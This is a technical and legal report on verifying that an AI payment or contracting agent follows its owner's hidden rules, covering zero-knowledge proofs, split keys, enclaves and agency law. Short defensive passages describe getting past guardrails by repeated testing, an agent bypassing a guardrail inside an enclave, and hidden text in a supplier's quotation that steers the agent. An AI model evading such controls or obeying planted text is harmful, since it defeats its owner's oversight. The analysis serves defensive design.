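The drawback is that proofs are slower, because an interpreter has to support every test in the rule language, even if a firm uses only three. An interpreter written as a circuit also needs room for the longest ruleset it will ever receive. Fatonie and colleagues accept the slowdown because only the firm has to do the proving, whereas new verifiers would burden everyone who relies on them. Their paper gives no timings, so it is unclear how much slower the proofs would be.

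Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8262 Reference Implementation* is sample code for a standard on compliance proofs. It has a separate verifier for each type of proof and keeps a history of versions. This design seems reasonable for legal requirements that rarely change, but less so for a supplier list.

### How an auditor matches rules to a past payment

Each version of the rules has its own entry in the registry, and the firm may not overwrite old entries. Suppose an auditor examines the pump payment a year later. The blockchain's record of the payment includes the policy root. The manufacturer gives the auditor the rules from that date and any salt it used. The auditor hashes them, confirms that the root covers this hash, and applies the rules to the payment. If the manufacturer had overwritten the entry, the old proof would still pass, but the auditor could no longer match any rules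 to it.

The auditor can recompute the hash only because ERC-8354 leaves it unblinded, whereas ERC-7812 normally mixes a secret key into each entry.

The draft seems to have a loophole that lets an engine apply last year's rules and still produce a valid proof against today's root. Old entries stay in the registry, so today's root also covers last year's rules. The proof has to show that the engine used rules covered by the root, but none of its nine fields gives the rules' version. The auditor could detect the outdated rules by applying the ones in force on the day of the payment. If the version number were a tenth field, the guard could catch the problem before the money moved.

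### Bad rules, faulty interpreters and outages

A firm whose only rule is "allow everything" can produce a valid verdict for any payment. The standard therefore prohibits treating a verdict as evidence that the policy is safe.

Like a faulty circuit, a faulty interpreter still produces valid proofs. In July, Fatonie and colleagues recommended that firms publish a machine-checkable proof that the interpreter matches a readable definition of the rule language. The August text suggests only a public record of the interpreter's specification, code and reviewers. This is much weaker, because the record only identifies who made each claim, as the text acknowledges, and a firm can make false entries.

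Having several people check the interpreter helps only if they are likely to make different mistakes. A commenter in the discussion thread at first cited four independent implementations of another specification. He later conceded that three came from people who had co-written the specification, or from one of them working alone. The fourth, by an outsider who had used different software, was the only one that revealed a problem.

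A firm can replace its interpreter to fix an error, but this can also change the meaning of every future verdict. The replacement triggers a public notice that rule changes never trigger, so outsiders can tell that the program itself has changed. Fatonie and colleagues advise treating an unannounced replacement as if the firm had shut down the domain.

The firm sets how long old rules remain usable. If it operates on several blockchains, their copies of the root lag behind the original, so the guards also accept roots that the firm has recently replaced. With a limit of one hour, a supplier removed from the list at 10:00 could still receive payments under the old rules until 11:00. A limit of zero would block legitimate payments whenever a copy was out of date. In an emergency, the firm can deactivate the domain immediately, but this stops all of its agents' payments.

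The agent also cannot pay while the policy engine is offline. If the engine issues verdicts that last longer, the agent can still make approved payments during short outages, but an approval also stays usable for longer after circumstances change.

### Why a signed "allow" may not be enough

A reviewer of the draft asked why the party that knows the rules doesn't check the action and sign the result. Fatonie and colleagues replied that everyone would then have to trust the signer, whereas a proof shows that the engine applied the hidden policy.

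This argument is weaker for the pump supplier than it sounds, because the manufacturer writes the rules and can get any payment approved by changing them first. The supplier would see that the policy's hash had changed, but not how the rules had changed. If the supplier trusts the manufacturer to write sensible rules, it might as well trust the manufacturer's signature.

The proof is more useful against an intruder. Someone who takes over an engine that signs its verdicts can sign "allow" for any payment. If the guard demands a proof, the intruder cannot get a $90,000 payment approved under a $50,000 cap without registering new rules, which would leave a public trace. The intruder could still falsify the month's total or, if the version loophole is real, apply an older, looser ruleset. A proof also helps when an outside body such as an insurer sets the rules and the firm runs the engine,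 because the firm cannot quietly ignore them.

### What the reference code enforces

The sample implementation does much less than the specification describes. On 5 August, Fatonie and colleagues wrote that their circuit was a compiled allowlist and that the interpreter was not yet working. The circuit proves that an exact action is on a list. It cannot compare an amount with a cap, so the manufacturer would have to put the hash of the $42,000 payment on the list beforehand.

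By 26 August, the specification by Fatonie and colleagues described the circuit as an interpreter but named only three requirements the circuit enforces: the action hash, the single-use value and the executor.

| The specification requires | What the authors say about the circuit |
|---|---|
| The rules match a registered hash | Checks a list against a policy root (5 August); not among the three requirements named on 26 August |
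| The action matches its hash | Enforced |
| The program computes the decision from the rules | Checks only whether the action is on the list (5 August) |
| The program computes the single-use value | Enforced |
| The proof is tied to the executor | Enforced |
| Rules can change without a new verification key | Not yet (5 August) |

The tests in the specification use a mock verifier, which accepts any proof unless set to fail, and submit the word "proof" in place of a real one. They can show that the guard rejects expired or repeated verdicts, but they don't test the cryptography. A separate test passes a real proof from the allowlist circuit through the guard. In early August there were 24 tests, and nobody had audited the code.

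### Other proposals and what they measured

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) reports timings for a working prototype. The agent in the prototype proves that it holds a certain secret key, that its plan matches a published hash, and that the plan and some private data satisfy a policy. Over 20 runs, making a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 309. Both figures include the time to start the software. The policy is part of the circuit, so changing the policy requires a new circuit.

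The prototype's circuit has only 531 equations, but computing SHA-256, the hash the prototype uses, normally takes more than 20,000 equations inside a circuit. The circuit therefore almost certainly takes the plan's hash as an input instead of computing it. If so, the proof does not show that the hash belongs to the plan that passed the policy, and other software has to ensure that they match.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also stress that a proof about a request does not show that the agent then carries out that request. ERC-8354 avoids this gap on a blockchain if the paying contract compares the hashes, because the comparison and the payment happen in the same transaction.

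An earlier proposal has only simulated timings. Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol*, report that a policy proof takes a median of 2.79 seconds, but they never made a proof. They drew the times from a random distribution whose median they had set in advance:

e^1.025 ≈ 2.79 seconds.

The paper's simulated attackers failed in all 20,000 attempts, but they never changed their approach. Its sample policy compares an agent's clearance with the classification of some data. Both numbers are public, so the verifier could compare them without a proof.

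*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives no timings but explains how to turn a policy into arithmetic. In this scheme, zero means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

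Suppose the approved suppliers have the numbers 3 and 7. For a payment to supplier s, the rule on suppliers and the cap become

P = (s − 3)²(s − 7)² + c,

where c is 0 if the amount is at most $50,000 and 1 otherwise.

| Payment | P | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $42,000 to supplier 7 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Allow |
| $42,000 to supplier 5 | 4 × 4 + 0 = 16 | Deny |
| $60,000 to supplier 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Deny |

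The agent would attach a proof that P is zero, and the hidden inputs could include the supplier numbers and the cap. The method needs care in proof systems whose numbers wrap around, because positive numbers can then add up to zero. Gabbay suggests Zinc, a proof system for whole numbers, as one possible basis. A compiler would translate each policy separately. He warns that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the compiler is free of bugs.

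*Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes proofs that a machine-learning model produced a particular output. It claims that combining such proofs with automated reasoning can provide guardrails for agents with over 99% accuracy, citing a companion paper by the same developers. As with Amazon's ARc, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of legitimate actions that the system blocks. A proof that a model ran correctly also doesn't show that its answer was right.

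### Bank transfers and ordinary service calls

ERC-8354 relies on several things that a blockchain provides and a bank does not. To use the same method for a bank transfer, the manufacturer would need a replacement for each:

| On the blockchain | For a bank transfer |
|---|---|
| A contract holds the money and pays only with a valid verdict | A gateway or the bank itself verifies the proof before paying, and the agent has no other access to the account |
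| Every transaction has a fixed format | The engine and the gateway write the account number, amount, currency and invoice number in the same way, so that their hashes match |
| The guard keeps one list of used verdicts | All servers that can pay share one list and lock it while they check and update it |
| The public registry keeps every policy hash | An outside log shows everyone the same hashes and prevents the firm from rewriting them |
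| A failed payment cancels the whole transaction | The verdict counts as used until the bank confirms that the transfer did not happen |
| Anyone can see that the payment went through | The bank signs a receipt that contains the action hash |

If the manufacturer runs the gateway itself, the supplier has to take the manufacturer's word that the gateway checks anything. It would be better for the bank to verify the proofs. The bank could then enforce the $50,000 cap without learning what the cap is, but the bank would have to agree and install the software.

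For a service call, the supplier's own server can verify the proof. The agent would attach the verdict and the proof to its order, as in Gopalakrishna's zk-attach/v0. The action hash would cover the server's address, the operation and its inputs, such as an order for 500 pumps.

At the speeds Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández measured, proving and verifying would add about two thirds of a second. That delay hardly matters for an order of pumps, but it would slow down an agent that buys thousands of one-cent price quotes. The agent could instead make one proof for a whole plan, but somebody would then have to ensure that the agent follows the plan.

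Outsiders also need a way to identify the program that applies the rules. Participants in the ERC-8354 discussion planned a registry that identifies each interpreter by the hash of its contract code. According to Fatonie and colleagues' thread, one participant runs a server that signs verdicts but has no contract code to hash. The participants later agreed that a hash of the exact checking logic could be used instead. A supplier would then notice if the firm announced a different program. But if the server only signs verdicts and produces no proofs, the hash does not show that the server is running that program.

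## Protected hardware and trusted signers as alternatives to proofs

A server that only signs verdicts cannot prove to the supplier which program produced them, and many payment systems do not provide such evidence. In these systems, the policy engine holds the signing key for the funds and signs a payment only if the rules allow it. Anyone who relies on the payment has to trust whoever runs the engine.

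### A policy engine that holds the key

Suppose the manufacturer's engine holds the only key to a wallet of USDC. The agent proposes to pay $42,000 for the pumps, and the engine signs the transfer if the rules allow it. Without a signature, the money cannot move. The supplier sees an ordinary payment and does not learn what the rules are or whether any exist. Nobody can use the approval for a different payee or amount, because the approval is the signature on this payment.

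Once the engine hands over the signature, it has little control over who submits it. In 98.7% of the 26,653 USDC authorisations that You et al. sampled on the Base blockchain, anyone who held the signature could have submitted it.

The operator is the weak point, because an employee with access to the engine could raise the cap to $500,000 and the signatures would look the same. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, makes this harder. Its signing software accepts a policy only if the policy's hash matches one that the principal has signed. This guarantee fails if the agent can reach the signing functions without going through the policy engine.

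### Splitting the key

A firm can also split the key so that no single machine can sign. *MPC-CMP*, a help page from the digital asset security company Fireblocks, describes how three servers or phones each generate a random number, called a key share, and keep it secret. Together they compute the wallet's public key, but the private key never exists in one place. Someone who steals two of the shares learns nothing about the private key.

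Schnorr's formula, z = w + ex, shows how this can work. The private key x is the sum of the three shares, and e is a hash that covers the payment. Each machine picks its own random number wᵢ and computes zᵢ = wᵢ + exᵢ. The three answers add up to a valid z for the whole key. In Gopalakrishna's small example, x was 7, w was 3, e was 5 and numbers wrapped at 11. Three machines could produce the same result like this:

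| Machine | Key share xᵢ | Random number wᵢ | Answer wᵢ + 5xᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 11, which wraps to 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 25, which wraps to 3 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 13, which wraps to 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 14, which wraps to 3 | 5 |

A single signer would also have produced 5, so the supplier cannot tell that three machines took part. A real protocol needs extra steps to stop a dishonest machine from choosing its numbers based on the others'. Computing Ethereum's usual signatures also involves multiplying secret numbers, which takes a longer exchange between the machines. Fireblocks' protocol needs four rounds of messages, but the machines can complete three of them before anyone proposes a payment.

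Normally the customer controls part of the key and Fireblocks controls the rest, so neither can sign alone. Each machine checks the payment against the policy before it helps sign. If a thief took over the manufacturer's machine and tried to pay $90,000, Fireblocks' servers could still block the payment.

The manufacturer can keep some of its rules from Fireblocks. Fireblocks' *Use cosigners for signing automation* explains that an automated co-signer (a machine that holds a share) can wait for approval from a server the customer runs. The manufacturer could apply its real cap and supplier list on that server and have Fireblocks enforce a looser limit of $60,000 as a backstop.

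This protects the supplier only if the manufacturer has set it up this way. According to Fireblocks' *Hosted MPC Overview*, a customer can host all three co-signers itself, which removes the outside check without changing the signature. Splitting the key also achieves little if one password opens every machine. The most dangerous kind of failure, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), is one in which an attacker compromises the agent, the policy engine and the signing system together.

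### From measurement to signature in an enclave

An enclave can show outsiders which program controls the key. Turnkey, a company that manages keys for digital wallets, runs both its policy engine and its signer in enclaves on Amazon's cloud. A June 2026 article by AWS and Turnkey says the system has been in production for almost four years, and that some customers use it to limit what AI agents can sign. Getting from a new enclave to a signed payment takes four steps:

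1. Measurement: when the enclave starts, Amazon's security module hashes the program and the operating system it runs on.
2. Attestation: the module signs these hashes. A chain of certificates links its signature to Amazon's root certificate.
3. Key release: the enclave does not yet have the master key that unlocks its secrets. Several Turnkey employees each hold a share of it. They build the program from source code themselves, compare their hashes with the attested ones, and send their shares only if the hashes match. Once enough shares arrive, the enclave reconstructs the master key.
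4. Signing: the policy engine checks the request and issues a signed ruling. The signer, in a separate enclave, verifies the ruling, decrypts the wallet's secret, signs the payment and discards the decrypted secret.

The enclaves have no permanent storage, so Turnkey keeps its customers' policies in an ordinary database. A dishonest administrator could try to restore an older, looser policy. Turnkey (2025) describes an extra enclave that prevents this by signing each customer's data and renewing the signature regularly, so that old copies expire.

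The engine allows a request without evaluating any policy if enough of the customer's "root" users approve it. A new customer starts with one root user, who can approve anything alone, so the manufacturer should require at least two approvals before it puts money in the wallet.

### What the supplier must know in advance

The supplier cannot judge an attestation without some information from elsewhere. It needs:

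- Amazon's root certificate, to check that the attestation is genuine
- the hash of a program that it, or a reviewer it trusts, has examined
- a way to confirm that the key that signed the verdict belongs to the attested enclave
- the hash of the current rules, if it wants to notice when they change

Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different programs, which makes it harder to get the program's hash. Turnkey uses build tools that always produce the same program from the same source code.

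Turnkey can also issue a signed proof of each policy decision if the customer turns this feature on, according to Turnkey's *Introducing Verifiable Policy Decisions*. The sample in the AWS article contains the customer's identifier, the time, the outcome "allow", and hashes of the customer's data and the context of the decision. The supplier could confirm that the engine approved something without seeing the rules, but it would need the data behind the context hash to match the approval to its own $42,000. The sample also has no field that shows whether a policy or the root users allowed the request.

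### Proof-of-Guardrail: a public filter around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to check a developer's safety claims, such as the claim that a filter, or guardrail, screens everything its agent says. Users cannot see whether such a claim is true. Publishing the agent would let them check, but developers want to keep its instructions secret.

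In this system, the enclave first loads a public program that contains the guardrail and computes the program's hash. The developer then loads the private agent, and the program passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. The enclave attests to the program's hash and to H(x, r), a hash of the question x and the answer r. The user compares the program's hash with that of the published code and recomputes H(x, r).

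The researchers tested this with an open-source agent called OpenClaw on Amazon's enclaves. Generating answers and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to make and 5 to verify. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough. Verification caught all 210 attempts to change the guardrail, the attestation or the answer.

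An answer can be unsafe even if its attestation is valid. One of the guardrails caught only 54% of the unsafe items in the test. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful text against it until some passes. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text instructions, not code.

The chat version has another gap. Its attestation covers the answer but not the question, so a developer could present a genuine "yes" as the answer to a different question.

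### When the rules are the secret

The manufacturer wants to keep its rules private, so it cannot publish the whole guardrail. It can publish the policy engine and load the rules into the enclave after the measurement, as Jin and colleagues do with the agent, but the attestation then covers only the engine.

The engine should identify the rules by putting their salted hash in every signed verdict, along with the payment's hash and the time. It should also accept only rules that the manufacturer has signed. Otherwise, whoever runs the host computer could load a ruleset that allows everything.

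Building the rules into the measured program would avoid these steps. But a measurement is an unsalted hash, so an outsider who had the rest of the program could work out the cap by trying values until the hash matched.

Secret rules are harder for an attacker to practise against than a public guardrail, because every attempt has to go to the real engine. But the supplier can't read them either. Cubist's *Introducing programmable key management policies* says customers can convince others by sharing an attestation together with their policy code. The manufacturer could not do this without revealing its rules.

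### Whether the figures come from the real ledger

A proof that the $42,000 fits within the monthly limit does not show that the committed total came from the accounting system. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. His stronger option is to keep the prover beside the database. If a firm's agent has to make the proof, the database can instead sign the data behind the commitment, so the agent sees the total but cannot change it.

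An outsider still cannot tell which program made the commitment, so Gopalakrishna ties each proof to an attestation. For the monthly total v, a check would go like this:

1. The gateway issues a nonce for this request.
2. The program in the enclave reads v and computes a Pedersen commitment C to it.
3. The enclave produces an attestation that contains the nonce and D = H(C, rule, version, nonce, payment).
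4. The program hashes the whole attestation into the challenges of its range proof.
5. The gateway checks the attestation's signature, the program's hash and the nonce, and recomputes D. It then verifies the proof and records the attestation's hash in its log.

Because of D, nobody can reuse the attestation with another commitment or payment. Step 4 prevents anyone from presenting the proof with a different attestation. The attestation and the proof must use the same nonce, or someone could combine a new attestation with an old proof. The approved program's hash is a signed rule, so a manipulated agent cannot approve a program of its own.

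Gopalakrishna argues that neither binding is enough by itself, but D seems to provide most of the binding, because it already ties the attested program to the commitment that the range proof is about.

No real enclave has produced these attestations yet. A mock authority signs them with a key that anyone can derive from public information, so anyone could forge one. Gopalakrishna acknowledges that his 21 unit tests and trial runs show that the steps work together, but not that they are secure. Real attestations would add several kilobytes to a 608-byte proof, and he has not measured how long they take to check. The firm would also have to register a new hash whenever it rebuilt the program.

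Real hardware would not fully solve the problem either. Amazon's enclaves have no network connection of their own, so the ledger's figures have to pass through the host computer, which could change them. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The measured program must contain information identifying the real ledger, and the enclave should receive the ledger's password only after attestation. The host could then block the figures but not read or alter them.

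He has not tested this either, but Turnkey already has an enclave that fetches web content over such a connection and signs it along with a timestamp.

The manufacturer's accounts could also be wrong or incomplete. If an insurer made the monthly limit a condition of its cover, it might want the total from the manufacturer's bank instead.

### Attacks on enclave hardware in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers published several enclave attacks that require physical access to the computer. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes one called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys using a device that sits between the processor and its memory and costs less than $1,000 to build. An attacker with stolen attestation keys can sign an attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to withstand physical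 attacks.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed *Fabricked*, an attack that needs no physical access. A malicious cloud operator could use it to read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued updates that fix the flaw.

The supplier therefore needs to know who controls the machine. If the enclave is in the manufacturer's building, the manufacturer has the physical access needed to forge a verdict. But an attestation does not always reveal the machine's location. One type of attestation from Google's cloud looks the same as one from a private lab, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves.

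Amazon's attestations show that the enclave runs in Amazon's cloud, but they don't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access, so the supplier has to trust Amazon.

Running the same check with several operators makes a false verdict easier to detect, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a disagreement. But each operator's enclave would hold the rules, so breaking into any one enclave would expose them.

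### Signer, enclave or proof

| | Signer that holds the key | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the supplier trusts | Whoever runs the engine; with a split key, at least one honest co-signer | The hardware maker, the data centre's operator and the program's reviewers | The cryptography and the reviewers of the circuit or interpreter |
| Speed | About as fast as the rule check itself | 98 ms to attest and 5 ms to verify in Jin and colleagues' test | 6 ms to prove one range, 352 ms for a small policy; no timings for a full interpreter |
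| Cost | An ordinary server, or a custody company's fees | About $140 a month for the server in the same test | Little computing for simple limits; roughly $0.50 to $1.25 per check on Ethereum at the prices assumed earlier |
| Complex or model-based checks | Any | Any that fit in the enclave; calls to an outside model require trust in its provider | Fixed rules; large language models are far too slow |
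| What an attacker gains by breaking it | Can make any payment from the wallet | Can forge verdicts and may read the rules and any keys inside | Can prove false statements, possibly without anyone noticing |

Proofs are least suited to rules that need a language model's judgement. Gopalakrishna cites a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. An enclave can instead run a suitable model and attest to its output, although the output may still be wrong.

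Enclaves can also use existing rule languages. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) translates its policies into Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, so nobody has to turn each rule into a circuit.

Enclaves can be combined with zero-knowledge proofs. Godson Chidubem Ani and Japhet Adams did this in *Autonomify*, a demonstration they built on a test network with software from the blockchain company Chainlink. An enclave holds a user's secret policy and makes zero-knowledge proofs that payments comply with it. A smart contract checks each proof before it pays. Someone who broke into the enclave could read the policy but could not prove that a forbidden payment complied, as long as the contract accepted only proofs for the right policy.

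*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing fixed limits close to the wallet and leaving judgement to other software and people. It calls zero-knowledge policy proofs a specialised technique that cannot replace a firm's own governance. For the pump purchase, a split-key signer run with an outside custodian would probably be enough, provided the custodian confirmed the arrangement to the supplier. An enclave or a proof would be worth the extra work if the supplier did not trust the custodian, or if a smart contract had to check the verdict itself.

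## Signing contracts: hidden limits and the authority to bind

A policy engine can check the $42,000 pump payment with only a few facts, such as the payee, the amount and the month's total. A contract is harder to check because its effect depends on its wording. It can also last for years, and one clause can undo the protection in another.

Suppose the supplier offers the manufacturer's agent a supply agreement instead of a single order. The manufacturer would buy $15,000 worth of pumps a month for 24 months, starting 1 January 2027. The agreement would renew for another 24 months unless one side cancels at least 90 days before the term ends. New York law would govern it, and the supplier's liability for faulty pumps would be capped at $100,000.

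Each monthly payment of $15,000 is well under the $50,000 cap, but the 24 payments total $360,000. If nobody at the manufacturer cancels by 2 October 2028, the commitment doubles to $720,000. The manufacturer's only contract rule requires a person to approve anything longer than 12 months, so the engine should send this agreement to a manager.

The supplier could try to avoid the manager by offering 12 months with automatic renewal. Whether that works depends on how the firm measures a contract's length:

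| What must not exceed 12 months | 24 months, then renews | 12 months, then renews | 24 months, but the buyer can leave on 30 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first term | Manager | Allow | Manager |
| The time until the buyer can first leave | Manager | Allow | Allow |
| The time the contract runs if nobody cancels | Manager | Manager | Manager |

The last formula is the safest because nobody has to remember a cancellation date, but it sends every renewing contract to a manager.

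### Which terms software can test

Once someone has extracted a contract's main terms as data, an engine can compare them with limits. The manufacturer's policy now covers only contract length, so the manufacturer would have to add rules for most of these terms.

| Term | Value in the agreement | Possible rule | What the value can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | $360,000 | At most $100,000 without approval | A clause that lets the supplier raise prices |
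| Length | 24 months | At most 12 months without approval | Automatic renewal |
| Governing law | New York | On a list of accepted laws | A separate clause that sends disputes to a foreign court |
| Supplier's liability cap | $100,000 | At least $100,000 | Losses that another clause excludes altogether |

Other questions need a person to read the whole agreement. Software may report that it found no warranty, but a person has to judge whether the firm needs one. That person also has to decide what "reasonable efforts" to deliver on time would require and which of two conflicting clauses applies.

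In the main test of Amazon's ARc, about one approval in 18 was wrong. This is only indirect evidence of how reliably language models extract such terms, because the test scored answers about documents. A start date is probably easier to extract than a liability cap with exceptions in three other clauses. The manufacturer could measure the error rate by running a model on old contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed.

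### Actual and apparent authority

If the agent signs the 24-month agreement without asking a manager, the manufacturer may still have to honour it. The usual US starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow. It distinguishes two ways an agent can bind a principal.

An agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take that action. Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did.

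Suppose a manufacturer tells its suppliers that a human buyer handles its purchasing contracts, but privately forbids her to sign for more than 12 months. If she signs for 24, she has no actual authority. But the manufacturer presented her as the person who signs, and the supplier doesn't know about the limit. If 24-month contracts are normal in the trade, she probably has apparent authority, and the agreement binds the manufacturer because it could have told the supplier about the limit and chose not to.

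Even if a supplier did not know the principal existed, section 2.06 prevents the principal from relying on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than a supplier would reasonably have assumed. If the manufacturer cancels the agent's permission, it has to tell its suppliers, because apparent authority lasts until a supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

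The supplier cannot rely on the agent's word alone. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent" and that reliance on it must be reasonably justified. An agent that has only ever placed $42,000 orders would therefore not gain authority to sign a $5 million contract by claiming to have it.

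A human buyer who exceeds her authority breaks a duty to her employer, which can claim its loss from her. An AI agent has no money to pay such a claim, so a manufacturer that uses one to buy goods would have to pursue the company that provides it.

### Is software an agent in law?

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, concludes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. On this view, an AI agent is a tool, and its signature is the manufacturer's own act. A hidden limit is then even less useful, because the manufacturer cannot argue that its tool lacked authority. It would need some other defence, such as a mistake that the supplier knew about.

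Other writers want to keep agency law but disagree about how well it fits. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that existing apparent-authority rules already make businesses responsible for what their chatbots promise, without treating the software as a person. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, considers the present rules inadequate because an AI agent can have hidden principals other than its user, and she would adapt the rules to account for them.

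Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal or careless agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai (2026) would use agency law to find the problems and software engineering to solve them, and argues that engineering controls can be stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human. The manufacturer's 12-month rule supports Desai's point. A signing service can refuse to sign a contract that breaks the rule, while the law can only make a human buyer pay after she has signed one. This protects the manufacturer, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss when the control fails.

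### Statutes on electronic agents

US statutes settle the narrower question of whether a contract is invalid merely because programs made it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the act, a contract or signature does not lose its legal effect merely because it is electronic. The conference slides *Delegating to Machines* explain that the act also recognises contracts between two "electronic agents", even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The manufacturer therefore cannot reject the supply agreement just because nobody there read it.

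The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule but also requires the electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. The act does not explain when an action meets this condition. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* discusses the condition and reports that a 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's own acts, while allowing defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation".

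UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on trade law, deals with attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The commission adopted this template in 2024, but it has no force until a state enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the two sides have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not change the attribution. The accompanying guide explains that attribution does not decide liability and that the article leaves agency law in place.

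Article 8, which states may leave out, offers a way to escape an unexpected action. The other side cannot rely on the action if two things are true:

- the user could not reasonably have expected it
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

If the supplier hid text in its quotation that made the agent accept 24 months, the manufacturer would have a good case under this article. An honest supplier that thought the agreement was routine could still enforce it.

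### What courts decided in 2026

No court appears to have ruled on whether a firm is bound when its AI agent signs a contract that exceeds a secret limit. The closest US appeal ruling, from the Ninth Circuit in August 2026, is about access to computers. It lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon's store. The assistant runs in a browser on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, as the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. The court therefore found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

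The court also called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to EFF, a digital rights group that supported this outcome in court. That language fits Kleinberger's view, but the judges were interpreting a computer-crime statute. Amazon can still bring contract claims after the ruling, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

China's Hangzhou Internet Court addressed authority more directly in January 2026, when it held that a chatbot's promise did not bind its developer. The chatbot had invented a university campus and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system cannot make binding declarations by itself and that the developer had not authorised this one to make any on its behalf. The second reason would not help the manufacturer, because it deliberately gave its agent the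 power to sign.

### Can a proof requirement serve as notice?

The manufacturer could tell suppliers about the 12-month rule, but they could then tailor their offers to it. The manufacturer could instead announce that its agent may sign a contract only with a valid proof that the contract complies with the manufacturer's policy.

The argument is that a proof gives the supplier evidence of actual authority, because it shows that the manufacturer's own rules permit the contract. Without a proof, the supplier has notice that the agent is not authorized to sign, so it cannot reasonably believe otherwise and there is no apparent authority. The limit stays secret in both cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* makes the related suggestion that providers use protocols to tell third parties how far an agent's authority extends.

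The notice has to reach the supplier. A page on the manufacturer's website is probably not enough if the supplier had no reason to look at it. The safest place for the notice is a framework agreement that both sides sign before the agent places any orders. Where the Model Law applies, the requirement could then count as an agreed procedure under article 7. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for automated contracts between businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. It might one day include such a procedure.

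The manufacturer must also follow its own rule that contracts need proofs. If it performs three contracts that came without them, the supplier can argue that the rule no longer applied. But the agent should not be able to waive the rule. A message such as "our proof system is down, please accept my signature" cannot create apparent authority, because it comes from the agent alone.

Article 8 of the Model Law fits the argument less well. The notice would help show that the supplier should have known something was wrong. But a firm that demands proofs because its agent might exceed its limits will find it hard to claim that it could not have expected this.

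A valid proof can also work against the manufacturer. Suppose its formula checks only a contract's first term, so the agent obtains a proof for a 12-month contract that renews automatically. Because the manufacturer has told suppliers to trust such proofs, it could hardly claim afterwards that the contract was unauthorised.

The proof must also apply to the document being signed, because a proof that "12 months" is within the limit is useless if the signed document has 24. The proof should include a hash of the whole document, and the document should state that the listed values prevail over any conflicting clause.

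No court appears to have considered the argument. In the Amazon case, the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. The argument seems strong if the supplier agreed to the requirement in writing, and weak against a new supplier whose software never received it.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Suppliers' software would find such notices more easily if firms published them in a standard place. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) does something similar for sellers' terms. The American Arbitration Association, which maintains the protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger, announced it on 24 June 2026 in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

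A seller puts a small file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to its terms. A draft from before the launch describes four levels, each of which adds to the record:

1. The agent finds the terms, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent.
2. The file contains a hash of the terms, so neither side can later substitute another text.
3. The buyer's agent signs an acceptance that covers the hash, the details of the deal and the time.
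4. The file also names a process for disputes and a contact.

The association stresses that this record does not make an agreement enforceable. It shows what the two sides agreed.

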